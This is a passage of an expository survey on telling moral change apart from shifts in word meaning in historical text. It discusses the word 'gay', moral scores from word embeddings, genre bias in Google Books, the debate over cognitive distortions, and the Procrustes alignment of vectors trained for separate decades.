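# Separating Moral Change from Changes in Word Meaning in Historical Text

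## How a change in word meaning can look like a change in values

Many studies of moral history now use large collections of dated text. Researchers give a word a moral score for each decade, based on how moral or immoral the words around it are. They treat a rise or fall in the score as a sign that people came to think better or worse of what the word names. This assumes that the word kept naming the same thing.

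"Gay" is the textbook case of a word whose meaning changed. According to *gay / gaycat* (2023), on the etymology website Wordorigins.org, its main sense was "light-hearted" from the late fourteenth century until the late twentieth, though it also had a lewder sense (a "gay house" in a novel of 1799 is a brothel). Homosexual people were calling themselves gay by the 1920s, and the wider public adopted that sense in the 1960s. Emms and Jayapal (2016), in *Dynamic Generative model for Diachronic Sense Emergence Detection*, estimated how often the word carried each of its senses in the books Google has scanned. The homosexual sense first rose from near zero around 1969, although the earliest citation in the Oxford English Dictionary dates from 1922. *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models* (2014) found that the words used most similarly to "gay" changed from "cheerful" and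 "pleasant" in 1900 to "lesbian" and "bisexual" in 2009.

The moral score of "gay" moved as well. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) computed scores spanning two centuries. "Gay" is morally irrelevant in them until the modern day, and the researchers link the later movement to the word's new meaning. The novelist of 1905 who described "a gay little soul" and the legal writer of 1990 who discussed discrimination against gay men were not disagreeing, because they were writing about different things. Yet someone who saw only the curve might conclude that a harmless thing had become a moral controversy.

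This mistake is easy to make even when the change in meaning is known. *Empowering Interdisciplinary Insights with Dynamic Graph Embedding Trajectories* (2024) describes how the meaning of "gay" changed, notes that the word came close to "forlorn" and "ugly" in the 1970s, and interprets this as reflecting society's struggle with its perceptions of homosexuality. That may be partly right, but the word's referent was also changing in those years, and the list of neighbouring words is not enough to determine how much of the movement came from hostility and how much from the change in referent.

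Moral change is a change in how people judge the same thing, practice or group, as when writers come to condemn slavery while still using "slavery" to mean the same institution. Semantic drift is a change in what speakers use a word to mean, for whatever reason. The two can happen together, as they did when "gay" came to refer to homosexual people while attitudes to them were changing. They are hardest to distinguish in words whose meaning includes a judgment, such as "boor", which once simply meant a peasant.

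Linguists draw a similar distinction, between cultural shift and linguistic drift, but it divides the cases differently. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, proposed two measures of change in a word's use. One tracks the word's overall movement and responds more to regular linguistic processes, such as the loosening of "promise" from "I promise" to "it promised to be exciting". The other tracks changes among the word's nearest neighbours and responds more to cultural causes, such as the invention of the cell phone, which gave "cell" a new sense. This was a useful early attempt to sort changes by cause, but it does not isolate moral change. The new sense of "cell" had a cultural cause, yet it could spread without any change in people's values.

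### From neighbouring words to a moral score

All these methods depend on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that you can infer a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky (2023), in *Computational modeling of semantic change*, trace it to two linguists in the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." For example, a reader who has never seen the word "cat" can work out a lot about its meaning from sentences in which a cat meows, drinks milk and goes to the vet.

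The simplest way to apply it is to count. For each word, a program records how often every other word occurs within a few places of it, and the resulting row of numbers is a vector for that word. Suppose, with invented counts, that "cat" occurs 4 times near "pet", 3 times near "street" and never near "speed", which gives (4, 3, 0). Let "dog" have (3, 4, 0) and "car" (0, 3, 4). The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity. To compute it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

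cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

All three vectors here have length 5, so "cat" and "dog" score 24/25, or 0.96, and "cat" and "car" score 9/25, or 0.36. Because the score is divided by length, a common word and a rare one can still count as alike if the words around them occur in the same proportions.

Most current work uses shorter vectors that a program learns, called word embeddings or word vectors. As Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky describe it, the program first gives every word a random list of numbers, typically 50 to 300 of them. It then runs through the text predicting words from their neighbours and adjusts the numbers a little after each error, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, and only the positions of words relative to one another matter, so researchers who train a separate set of vectors for each decade need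 a way to make the sets comparable.

Each word has only one learned vector of this kind, however many senses it has, and the vector behaves like an average in which the most common sense counts most. Newer systems, called contextual language models, produce a separate vector, called a token vector, for each occurrence of a word in its sentence. Researchers can sort token vectors by sense, or average them to get one vector for the word in each period.

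To measure a word's moral associations from its vector, researchers choose seed words that represent categories such as virtue and vice. In the simplest method, they average the vectors of the virtue words and the vice words separately, then draw an axis from the vice average to the virtue average. A word's position on this axis is its moral polarity, which indicates whether its moral associations are mainly positive or negative. To measure moral relevance, which is how strongly a word is associated with moral matters, good or bad, they also need morally neutral seed words.

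The seed words usually come from Moral Foundations Theory, a social psychology theory that Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed to explain how human morality is built and varies between cultures. They proposed five foundations, each with a positive and a negative pole: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009, lists words for each of the ten poles. They compiled it to study people of their own time, so applying it to text from 1810 is an extrapolation.

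### The two usual corpora

Studies of English mostly use one of two corpora, Google Books or the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). The version of Google Books that Xie and colleagues used has about 850 billion words of English from 1800 to 1999. COHA is much smaller, with about 410 million words from 1810 to 2009, but its compiler, Mark Davies, chose the texts to balance the genres.

Larger corpora give more accurate results. Xie and colleagues removed seed words one at a time and tested whether the remaining ones could classify the removed word correctly. Using vectors from the 1990s, their simplest model got the polarity right for 90 per cent of the words with Google Books and 80 per cent with the smaller COHA. On the harder task of choosing among the ten categories, the figures were 59 and 40 per cent. In COHA's earliest decades, some of these categories had no usable seed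 vectors.

Google, on the other hand, releases what Emms and Jayapal call a frequency table. It lists phrases of up to five words with the number of times each occurs per year, and it leaves out five-word phrases that occur fewer than 40 times in total. Researchers can't trace a strange score back to the page that produced it, and five words give little context for telling one sense from another. COHA has running text, but with errors. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) examined samples from a cleaned version of COHA that the organisers of a widely used test of change-detection methods had processed further. They found 19 cut-off sentences and 7 words garbled by scanning software in 100 lines from the earlier period, and 10 cut-off sentences and no garbled words in 100 lines from the later period. Some sentences were cut off because COHA masks certain words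 for copyright reasons and the test's organisers split sentences at the masks.

### Five reasons for a moving score

A moral score can move because people changed their judgment of the same thing, which is what the researcher hopes to find. This probably happened to "poverty" in the legal texts that *AETAS* (2025) analyses. The word moves away from the language of moral failing and, by the 1900s, has neighbours such as "ill-health" and "schemes". The condition it names stayed much the same, but people seem to have attached less blame to it. The timing is uncertain, since a court in the 1850s had already recommended a woman to mercy "in consequence of her poverty".

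The score can also change because the word comes to refer to something else. In the same texts, people in the 1750s bring an offender to "justice", while in the 1900s the word is part of a judge's title, as in "Mr. Justice Bray". A falling moral score for "justice" in this corpus would not be evidence that people valued justice less.

Changes in the meaning of seed words are a less visible cause. "Justice" would be a natural seed word for fairness, but if its use drifts towards the names of judges, the fairness scale shifts with it, and the scores of all other words change even if their meanings have not. The risk is real over long periods. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) built separate lists of positive and negative words for successive decades over 150 years. More than 5 per cent of positive or negative words switched to the opposite sentiment,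 and more than a quarter of all words changed label when moves to and from neutral are included. "Worldly", for example, once described a sinful attachment to material things but became a compliment for sophistication.

Corpus composition, the mix of genres, authors and subjects, can change while the language stays the same. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) unintentionally demonstrates this by comparing the senses of "heart" in two hand-annotated collections of American English, one from 1993 and one from around 2013. The bodily organ accounts for 35 per cent of uses in the older collection and none in the newer. Americans still called the organ a heart in 2013, but the two collections contain different kinds of text. They are also small (200,000 and 500,000 words), and the survey warns that they are fit only for illustration. Subjects matter as much as genres. *Diachronic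 word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) mentions that "Iraq" and "Syria" became associated with war after armed conflicts began there. On an axis from harm to care, such a country's name would move towards harm, whether or not anyone judged the country more harshly.

The remaining problem is estimation noise. Training starts from random numbers, and a word's vector improves only when the word occurs, so a rare word's vector may still be far from its proper place when training stops. Dividing a corpus into shorter periods makes this worse, because each period contains fewer occurrences of each word. The noise also may not average out over time. If garbled words are more common in older text, as in the COHA samples that Phan-Tat and colleagues checked, the error will also follow a trend over time.

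### Splitting the change into shares and judgments

Demographers have long dealt with the same kind of problem. A country's death rate can rise while the death rate at every age falls, because the population has grown older. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the change in an overall rate like this into a part due to the population's make-up and a part due to the rates within each group. *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups* (Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós, 2024) sets out the formulas. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas-Romo) proves a related formula and applies it to change over time.

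The method carries over to words, with senses in the place of age groups. Let p be a sense's share, the fraction of the word's uses in a period that carry that sense, and let m be the moral score of the word when it carries it. The word's score S is then the sum over its senses:

S = Σ p × m

With a prime for the later period, the change in S splits into two sums:

S′ − S = Σ (p′ − p) × (m + m′)/2 + Σ (p + p′)/2 × (m′ − m)

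The first sum is the part of the change due to shares, and it multiplies each sense's change in share by that sense's mean score. The second is the part due to judgments, and it multiplies each sense's change in score by its mean share. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the two parts add up exactly to the total change.

This example uses invented numbers for the word "gay". The cheerful sense scores +0.40 in both periods, but its share of uses falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The homosexual sense's share rises from 0.05 to 0.95, and its score improves from −0.60 to −0.20.

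| Sense | Share, early | Share, late | Score, early | Score, late | Part from shares | Part from judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| homosexual | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.36 | +0.20 |
| whole word | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.20 |

The word's score drops from 0.35 to −0.17, a change of −0.52. Changes in the shares contribute −0.72, and changes in the judgments contribute +0.20. Anyone who read the word's score as an attitude would report growing condemnation, even though the only attitude that changed had become milder.

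The total of −0.72 can be interpreted, but not the two entries of −0.36 above it. Riffe and colleagues warn that the share effect of a single group has no interpretation of its own. Here, adding 0.40 to every score only moves the zero point of the scale, yet it changes the share entries to −0.72 for the cheerful sense and 0 for the homosexual sense, while their sum stays the same.

Using the mean of the two periods is also a convention. Weighting the improved judgment by the early share of 0.05 gives contributions of +0.02 from judgments and −0.54 from shares. Weighting it by the late share of 0.95 gives +0.38 and −0.90. Both versions add up to −0.52. The signs agree in this example, but the sizes depend a good deal on the choice.

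How well the formula fits real vectors depends on the kind of vector. It is exact for averaged token vectors projected onto a fixed axis. If 95 of 100 occurrences have the cheerful sense, the average of all 100 vectors is 0.95 times the average for that sense plus 0.05 times the average for the other sense, and projection preserves such sums. Cosine similarity does not preserve them, because it divides by the length of the averaged vector, which shrinks when the senses point in different directions.

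When each word has a single vector, the formula is an approximation. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proved that, under an idealised model of how text arises, the vector of a word with two senses approaches the share-weighted sum of the two sense vectors as the corpus grows. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single tokens, training vectors for the tokens, and comparing these with the predicted sums. With ten merged pairs and GloVe, a standard training method, the cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors was 0.91 and the relative error was 0.29. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. The approximation is close enough to explain why a word's vector moves when one sense overtakes another, but not to estimate each sense's share to two decimal places.

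The part of the change attributed to judgments also needs care, because it includes everything that alters a sense's score, m. If the seed words drift, m changes. It may also change if a later decade of the corpus holds more sermons or crime reports, even if nobody's values have changed. The formula removes only the effect of shifting shares, so the other causes need separate checks. The opposite error is to hold the sense scores fixed. The survey that compared uses of "heart" gave every positive sense a fixed score of 1 and the rest 0, and the word's score rose from 0.15 to 0.97. Linguists call such a rise amelioration. Under that scoring, the rise comes entirely from changes in the senses' shares, and the survey could not have detected a change in judgment.

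A sense of a word has no score in periods when the word was not used that way. In the Google data, "gay" almost never means homosexual before the late 1960s, so the word gives almost no evidence of what writers in 1900 thought about homosexual people. A researcher who wants to measure that attitude needs to look up the terms writers used for them at the time.

Finally, someone has to decide which sense each occurrence carries. Phan-Tat and colleagues point out that the boundaries between senses are rarely sharp and that analysts construct inventories of senses from usage. In the test whose texts they examined, annotators judged how closely pairs of uses were related in meaning, and their agreement for English was moderate, at about 0.52. Some uses of "gay" are also undecidable. The cover of an American song sheet of 1868, *The Gay Young Clerk in the Dry Goods Store*, shows a dandyish young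 man, and the lyrics call him "nobody's beau". Wordorigins.org takes the plain sense to be "light-hearted". It allows that the character may be queer, but adds that this would not prove the word had that meaning at the time.

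## Counting moral words in digitized books

The first large studies of moral language in books counted words, without using vectors or sense labels. In December 2010 Jean-Baptiste Michel, Erez Lieberman Aiden and colleagues, working with Google, published a paper in *Science* presenting word counts from millions of scanned books. Anyone can look up such counts in Google's Ngram Viewer, a web page that graphs the frequency of any word or short phrase over time. A word's frequency in a given year is its share of all the words in that year's books.

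Psychologists soon treated these curves as measures of cultural salience, or how much a concept occupied people at the time, reasoning that authors write more about what matters to them and their readers. A word count does not show how people judge a thing, since defenders and opponents of slavery both use the word "slavery". But a long decline in words for virtue would still suggest that people's values had changed, if the decline had no other cause.

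### Fifty virtues and 304 moral terms

Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, used twentieth-century American books to test their prediction that growing individualism had made Americans write less about virtue. Their first study found a decline in general moral terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience". The second found that words for 37 of fifty specific virtues became rarer. A column in the Press Herald reports falls of 66 per cent for words related to courage, 56 for compassion, 52 for humility and 49 for gratitude. Words for fairness became more common, as did "discipline" and "dependability". The Kesebirs considered these the virtues most relevant to economic production and exchange.

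The result depends on how the words are combined. The Kesebirs correlated each word's frequency with the year, so every word counted equally. Prinzing, a researcher in character education, fitted one model per century to the same fifty words together, using data from 1800 to 2022. He found a decline in the nineteenth century, no significant change between 1900 and 1999, and a rise after 2000 about as steep as the earlier decline. His confidence interval for the twentieth century rules out an average decline a sixth as steep as the nineteenth century's, or steeper. Both results can be right because Prinzing used raw frequencies, where a common word like "love" outweighs many rare ones like "humbleness", so most of the words can become rarer while the average barely changes.

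In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) counted words for vices as well as virtues. They tracked 304 terms from the Moral Foundations Dictionary in English-language books published in any country between 1900 and 2007. The terms form six sets. Five correspond to the five moral foundations, with loyalty labeled "Ingroup" and sanctity labeled "Purity". The sixth, general morality, contains words such as "good", "bad", "evil" and "character". About half the terms are stems like "rebel*", and for each of these they added up the counts of the three most common words with that stem.

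To keep common words from dominating the averages, the researchers expressed each term's yearly frequency as a percentage of its peak, then averaged the terms in each set. They split each set randomly in half and checked whether the two halves rose and fell together.

| Set | Agreement between halves | Correlation with year | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General morality | 0.99 | −0.92 | steep fall until about 1980, then a sharp rise |
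| Purity | 0.99 | −0.88 | much the same |
| Ingroup | 0.98 | 0.97 | steady rise |
| Authority | 0.93 | −0.37 | fall until about 1950, peak in the late 1960s, then a fall |
| Harm | 0.90 | −0.06 | gentle fall until about 1960, steep rise from about 1980 |
| Fairness | −0.82 | 0.24 | nearly flat, falling from the late 1970s |

Wheeler and colleagues tentatively divided the century into five periods. They saw a "gathering crisis of authority" between the Second World War and 1968, and a "re-moralization" after 1980, which they linked to the conservative governments of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. They did not find that a morality of individual rights had steadily replaced one of group loyalty and order.

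The Fairness curve is close to meaningless, as the researchers recognised, because half of its words became rarer when the other half became more common. High agreement between the halves of the other sets makes noise less of a concern, but it doesn't show what caused the changes, because words also move together when they occur in the same kinds of book. The curves for general morality and Purity correlate at 0.98. Within Purity, the virtue and vice words correlate at 0.99, so mentions of purity and of its violation rose and fell together. A change in the amount of religious and moralising writing would explain this at least as well as a change in what writers approved of.

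### What a falling count can mean

"Charity" is one of the Kesebirs' fifty virtues. A drop in its frequency could mean that Americans came to care less about charity, but the word's meaning also changed. Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary begins its entry for "charity" with love, benevolence and good will, and lists giving to the poor only later. Today the word mostly means help for the needy, or an organisation that provides it. A count combines all these uses, so it can fall because writers drop the old sense, or rise because there are more charities to write about, regardless of how much people value loving their neighbours.

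A word's count can also fall because another word replaces it. In the King James Bible of 1611, Paul names faith, hope and charity and calls charity the greatest. The Revised Version of 1881 uses "love" in the same verse. The revisers renamed the virtue without thinking less of it. "Love" is also among the fifty words, so this substitution lowers one count and raises another. Preachers often quote that chapter, so a library that takes in fewer sermons will contain "charity" less often, even if preachers use the word as much as before.

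Critics raised the problem of substitution as soon as the virtue studies reached the newspapers. The New Republic pointed out that "humbleness" had declined while "down to earth" was spreading. A critic quoted in the blog post *the same problems* (2013) noted that people a century ago used "steadfast" even more than people now use "dependable", which weakens the claim that dependability is a newly prized commercial virtue. Another blog, The Lousy Linguist (2013), quotes the linguist Robin Lakoff's objection that "new words may replace familiar ones but have similar meanings". These single examples don't show how much of the overall decline substitution explains. They do fit the difference between the Kesebirs' result and Prinzing's, which would appear if writers settled on fewer, more common words for the same virtues.

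The choice of words can also bias the results. In *how not to do things with words*, the literary scholar Underwood (2012) objected that the Kesebirs' list came from a thesaurus and paid volunteers on the internet, and so reflected present-day ideas of morality. Someone listing words for leadership today might choose "professional" but is unlikely to think of "loud-voiced", Homer's praise for Achilles. Underwood suggests that "professional" may itself be a modern word of moral praise missing from the list. It is hard to tell which way the trend is biased, because leaving out new moral words makes morality seem to decline, while leaving out forgotten ones makes it seem to grow.

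In Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?*, the linguist Mark Liberman asked how many of any fifty words one should expect to decline in frequency. If frequencies changed at random, the baseline would be half. Before calling it remarkable that 74 per cent of the words declined, one has to show that the corpus has no general tendency to make words of this kind, or words in general, rarer. Liberman thought there was good reason to believe it has both tendencies.

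### One copy of every book

A word's frequency is a share, so it falls whenever something else takes up more of the page. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, looked for what had been taking up more of it. They compared decades using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of word frequencies are:

D = H(M) − ½ (H(P) + H(Q))

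P and Q are the word frequencies of the two decades, M is their average, and H is the entropy, the average number of bits per word that an efficient code needs. D is 0 when the decades use all words equally often and 1 when they share no words. It is also a sum with one term for each word:

−m log₂ m + ½ (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Here p and q are the word's frequencies in the two decades, and m is their average. The researchers could then rank words by how much each contributed to the difference.

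The opening and closing parentheses contributed most to the change in the general English set between the 1950s and the 1980s, and both became much more common. Years such as "1975" made up 19 of the top 30 contributors, and "data", "model" and "percent" also became more common. "Figure" with a capital letter, as in a diagram caption, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. Pechenick and colleagues concluded that scientific writing made up a growing part of the corpus throughout the twentieth century. Even the first set Google labelled as fiction, released in 2009, contained many words like "patients" and "therapy", apparently from medical journals, though the 2012 fiction set was largely free of them.

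The decomposition formula from the previous section shows how this affects a moral word's frequency if genres replace senses. In an invented example, "courage" occurs 50 times per million words in general books and 5 times per million in scientific ones, and science grows from 10 to 40 per cent of the corpus. The word's overall frequency falls from 45.5 to 32 per million, a drop of 30 per cent, although its frequency within each genre stays the same.

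Such a shift can explain much of the 66 per cent fall that the Kesebirs found, but probably not all of it. Even if scientific texts never used a courage word, the other books would have to shrink to about a third of their original share to produce a fall that large. Other genres may have contributed, and Underwood mentions conduct books and admiring biographies as candidates. Nobody can check this directly in the public files, because Google leaves out the details of individual books for copyright reasons.

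Wheeler and colleagues knew of the problem but argued that growing amounts of neutral scientific writing should have kept their moral sets from rising, and some rose anyway. This is only partly convincing, because the set that rose most steadily, Ingroup, includes the word "group", which is common in scientific writing. One word cannot produce the trend of a whole set, but it shows that more science can raise a "moral" count as well as lower it. The nineteenth-century decline in virtue words that Prinzing found has a similar weakness. Pechenick and colleagues found that "church", "God" and "religion" became rarer between the 1830s and the 1860s. Religious books may have become a smaller part of the collection, or Americans and Britons may have become less religious, and either change would have made virtue words rarer too.

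The corpus also includes roughly one copy of each book, so a manual of good conduct that sold a million copies counts no more than an unread dissertation of the same length. A productive author, however, can strongly affect word frequencies. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. Although Hitler clearly mattered more to people at the time, "Lanny" is more frequent than "Hitler" in the 2012 fiction set for most of the war.

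### The dispute over cognitive distortions

The fullest argument about composition concerns phrases that are not moral. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) asked whether societies can become more or less depressed. Cognitive distortions are inaccurate and overly negative habits of thought that therapists associate with depression, such as expecting a meeting to be "a complete disaster". A panel of experts chose 241 short English phrases as markers of these distortions, and the team translated them into Spanish and German. For example, "everyone thinks" marks mind-reading, and "I am a" marks labeling oneself, whatever word follows, so "I am a lady" counts as well as "I am a loser".

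To approximate the number of sentences published each year, Bollen and colleagues counted full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and they divided each phrase's yearly count by that total. They then subtracted the phrase's average for 1895 to 2019 and divided by its standard deviation, which put rare and common phrases on the same scale. In American books, the median score across phrases fell to its lowest point in 1978, then climbed to almost two standard deviations above earlier levels, except for a peak in 1899. The median began to climb in Spanish books in 1984 and jumped in German books in 2007. It also peaked in German books after each world war, which the researchers took as a sign that use of the phrases reflects distress.

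They compared these curves with 10,000 sets of random phrases of the same lengths. The American levels were below those of the random sets from the 1920s to the 1990s, but well above them in recent years.

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, replied that the mix of books in the collection had changed. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) summarises the argument as Benjamin Schmidt first made it on Twitter. Google scanned the older books in libraries but got the newer ones through agreements with publishers, and the mix changed dramatically around 2000. The share of fiction grew, and "I am a" is more common in novels than in legal treatises. Publishers also sold many reprints of old books, and the frequency of "thou", "thee" and "thy" rose sharply around 2016. Schmidt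 had warned on his blog years earlier that careful users do not treat the books after 2000 as evidence of anything.

In their letter, Schmidt and his co-authors showed that words relatively frequent in fiction also tended to rise more in frequency. They also showed that the frequency of the 241 phrases closely followed that of the separate words in them. "I am a" could therefore have spread simply because "I" and "am" did, without any change in how people think of themselves.

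Bollen's team replied in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021). They agreed that the phrases are about 43 per cent more common in fiction than in English overall, but calculated that the growth of fiction would raise their frequency by only 16 per cent between 1980 and 2019. They said that the random phrases already controlled for changes in the corpus. When they subtracted all the counts in Google's fiction set from the English counts and repeated the analysis, the curve hardly changed. They replied to the second test that every use of the phrase "completely bad" is also a use of the words "completely" and "bad".

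The subtraction is the best of these answers, and it makes labelled fiction an unlikely explanation for the whole surge. The others are weaker. The 16 per cent is hard to compare with a curve measured in standard deviations, because for a phrase whose standard deviation is 8 per cent of its average, a 16 per cent rise is two standard deviations. The random phrases matched the chosen ones in length and had to occur in most years, but they did not have to be equally common in fiction, so they could not reveal the effect Schmidt's group had in mind. And although "completely" may suggest black-and-white thinking by itself, "I", "am" and "a" do not.

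The subtraction also removes only books that a library or publisher identified as fiction. It leaves unlabelled novels in place and cannot correct for changes within non-fiction, such as more memoirs and self-help books from publishers and fewer academic works from libraries. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the phrases became more common in Google's files, beyond what labelled fiction can explain, but not that people in general thought in more distorted ways. How to measure distorted thinking is unsettled even for individuals. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, published in 2026, used the same 241 phrases and calls the detection of cognitive distortions in online chats an open question.

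### Other corpora and a fixed genre

Bollen and one of his co-authors, Marten Scheffer, then worked with two other researchers on *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021), which measured how much the genres had shifted. The study compared words like "believe", "faith" and "feel" with words like "data", "method" and "percent". The first group declined relative to the second from 1850 until about 1980 and then recovered. The researchers estimated that fiction made up about 5 per cent of the English corpus until 1975 and about 35 per cent in recent years. The trends had the same direction in fiction and in the rest of the corpus, but the recent recovery was weaker without fiction.

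The growth of fiction in the data may also affect the moral counts. Scheffer and colleagues include "faith" and "wisdom" in their list of intuitive words and name "compassion" and "forgiveness" as typical of the same trend. All four are among the fifty virtues whose use Prinzing found had grown since 2000, and some of that growth may come from novels. The moral revival that Wheeler and colleagues dated from about 1980 also coincides with the growth of fiction, although they used an earlier release of the data, which may have had a different mix of books.

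Scheffer's team also found the same fall and recovery in the *New York Times*. In *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition*, DeDeo repeated the count in that newspaper and three others, leaving out "unit", "model" and "size" because they seemed to come mostly from advertisements. All four newspapers moved towards rational words over the long run, but the return to intuitive words was much less consistent. It began in the 1950s in *The Guardian*, was weak and came only after the 1980s in the Pittsburgh and Santa Fe newspapers, and in none of the four did it accelerate after 2000 as it did in Google Books. The change was also smaller in the *New York Times*, about 50 per cent compared with a factor of three in the books. DeDeo did not count the 241 phrases, so his results do not directly refute Bollen, but they are a reason to distrust sudden changes after 2000 that appear only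 in Google's data.

The usual remedy is to keep to one genre. Pechenick and colleagues advised researchers to use only the 2012 fiction set or to correct for the biases of the full corpus. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* recommends the fiction set as a second test, and cites a decline in mood words that appears in both fiction and the general corpus. *Ousiometrics*, which measures the emotional meaning of words, also uses the 2019 fiction set because it contains relatively little science. A trend that holds within fiction can't be due to the growth of scientific writing. It may still be due to a change in the kinds of novels publishers release, and it is weak evidence about sermons, laws or newspapers.

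Researchers who want other genres need a corpus that records what kind of text each one is. COHA is one option because it is balanced by genre, but it is too small to give reliable counts of rare virtue words. Another is HathiTrust+Bookworm, which Schmidt built with Peter Organisciak and J. Stephen Downie. According to Broadstreet, users can restrict a curve to certain library subject classes or places of publication. In *A Quantitative Literary History of 2,958 Nineteenth-Century British Novels*, Heuser and Le-Khac (2012) kept to a single genre and avoided a modern word list. As Underwood describes it, they first looked for groups of words that belonged together in the novels of the period, then followed those groups over time.

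None of this helps if a word changes its meaning in every genre at once, but comparing different sources from the same years can help. Broadstreet describes a study by Sebastian Ottinger and Max Winkler of racist "hate stories" in Southern newspapers. After the Populists, a party with black and white supporters, threatened the Democrats in the 1892 election, these stories increased only in papers affiliated with the Democratic party. A change in the English language would have affected the other papers as well.

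## Word vectors for each decade and the rotation that lines them up

Unlike word counts, word vectors reflect the contexts a word appears in, such as whether writers mention slavery alongside cruelty or the price of cotton. Researchers can train a separate set of vectors for each decade to track how these contexts change. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, set out the procedure that most later studies adopted. They divided six collections of English, French, German and Chinese text into decades, leaving out Google's books from the 2000s because Google had changed how it sampled them. They built vectors in three ways and compared the results.

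### Three kinds of vector

All three methods start from the words that occur within four places of a given word. Raw counts are a poor guide, because "the" occurs near almost everything. The simplest of the three methods therefore compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The result is called positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI:

M_ij = max{ log [ p(w_i, c_j) / (p(w_i) p(c_j)) ] − α, 0 }

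Here p(w_i, c_j) is the probability of finding word i with context word j, and the two probabilities in the denominator are those of each word on its own. Hamilton and colleagues set the threshold α to log 5, so a pair scores zero unless it occurs more than five times as often as expected by chance. If "cruelty" occurred near "slavery" 20 times as often as expected by chance, the entry would be log 20 − log 5, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A word's vector is its row in this table, which has a column for every context word and is mostly zeros.

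The second method compresses the table by singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any table as a product of three matrices:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

U has a row for each word, V has a row for each context word, and Σ holds the singular values, which are non-negative numbers in descending order. Keeping only the 300 largest gives the closest approximation to the table that 300 dimensions allow. The vector for word i is then row i of U Σ^γ, where an exponent γ below 1 reduces the influence of the largest dimensions. This compression can give similar vectors to a word that occurs near "cruelty" and another that occurs near "brutality", even if the two words share no neighbours.

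The third method, skip-gram with negative sampling, is the one in the well-known program word2vec. It learns two vectors for each word, w for its role as a word and c for its role as a neighbour of other words, and adjusts them until

p(c_j | w_i) ∝ exp(w_i · c_j)

The larger the product of the two vectors, the higher the probability the program assigns to finding word j near word i. Computing exact probabilities would require a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step, so the program instead raises the product for each observed neighbour and lowers it for a few randomly drawn words, called "negative samples".

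The researchers first tested the 1990s vectors against people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The correlation was 0.74 for SVD, 0.69 for PPMI and 0.65 for skip-gram. All three describe a single decade reasonably well, but comparing decades raises another problem.

### Why separate runs do not line up

PPMI vectors from different decades are directly comparable, because each column belongs to a named context word. The 300 numbers in a skip-gram vector have no such labels. Training depends only on the products w · c, and these stay the same if one turns all the vectors together. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or mirrors vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Such a matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Then

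(Qw) · (Qc) = wᵀQᵀQc = w · c

The rotated vectors predict the text exactly as well as the originals, so which version training produces depends on its random starting values. SVD has a similar problem. Reversing the signs in one column of U and the matching column of V leaves their product unchanged, and a dimension that ranks third in one decade may rank fifth in the next.

An invented example with two dimensions shows the effect.

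| | First run | Second run | Similarity of the word with itself across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slavery" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| "cruelty" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Similarity between the two words | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

The two words are equally close together in both runs, so the relationship between them is the same. Yet each word's vector in the first run has a similarity of 0 with its vector in the second. If the first run came from the 1850s and the second from the 1950s, comparing the vectors directly would make it look as if "slavery" had taken on an entirely new meaning.

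### Finding the rotation

The remedy is to rotate one set of vectors, without stretching it, until it fits the other as closely as possible. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in a 1964 thesis.

Let X contain the vectors to be turned, with one column x_i for each word, and let Y contain the target vectors y_i for the same words in the same order. The aim is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that makes the total squared distance as small as possible:

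‖QX − Y‖² = Σ |Qx_i − y_i|²

Multiplying out the squares gives

Σ |Qx_i|² + Σ |y_i|² − 2 Σ y_i · Qx_i

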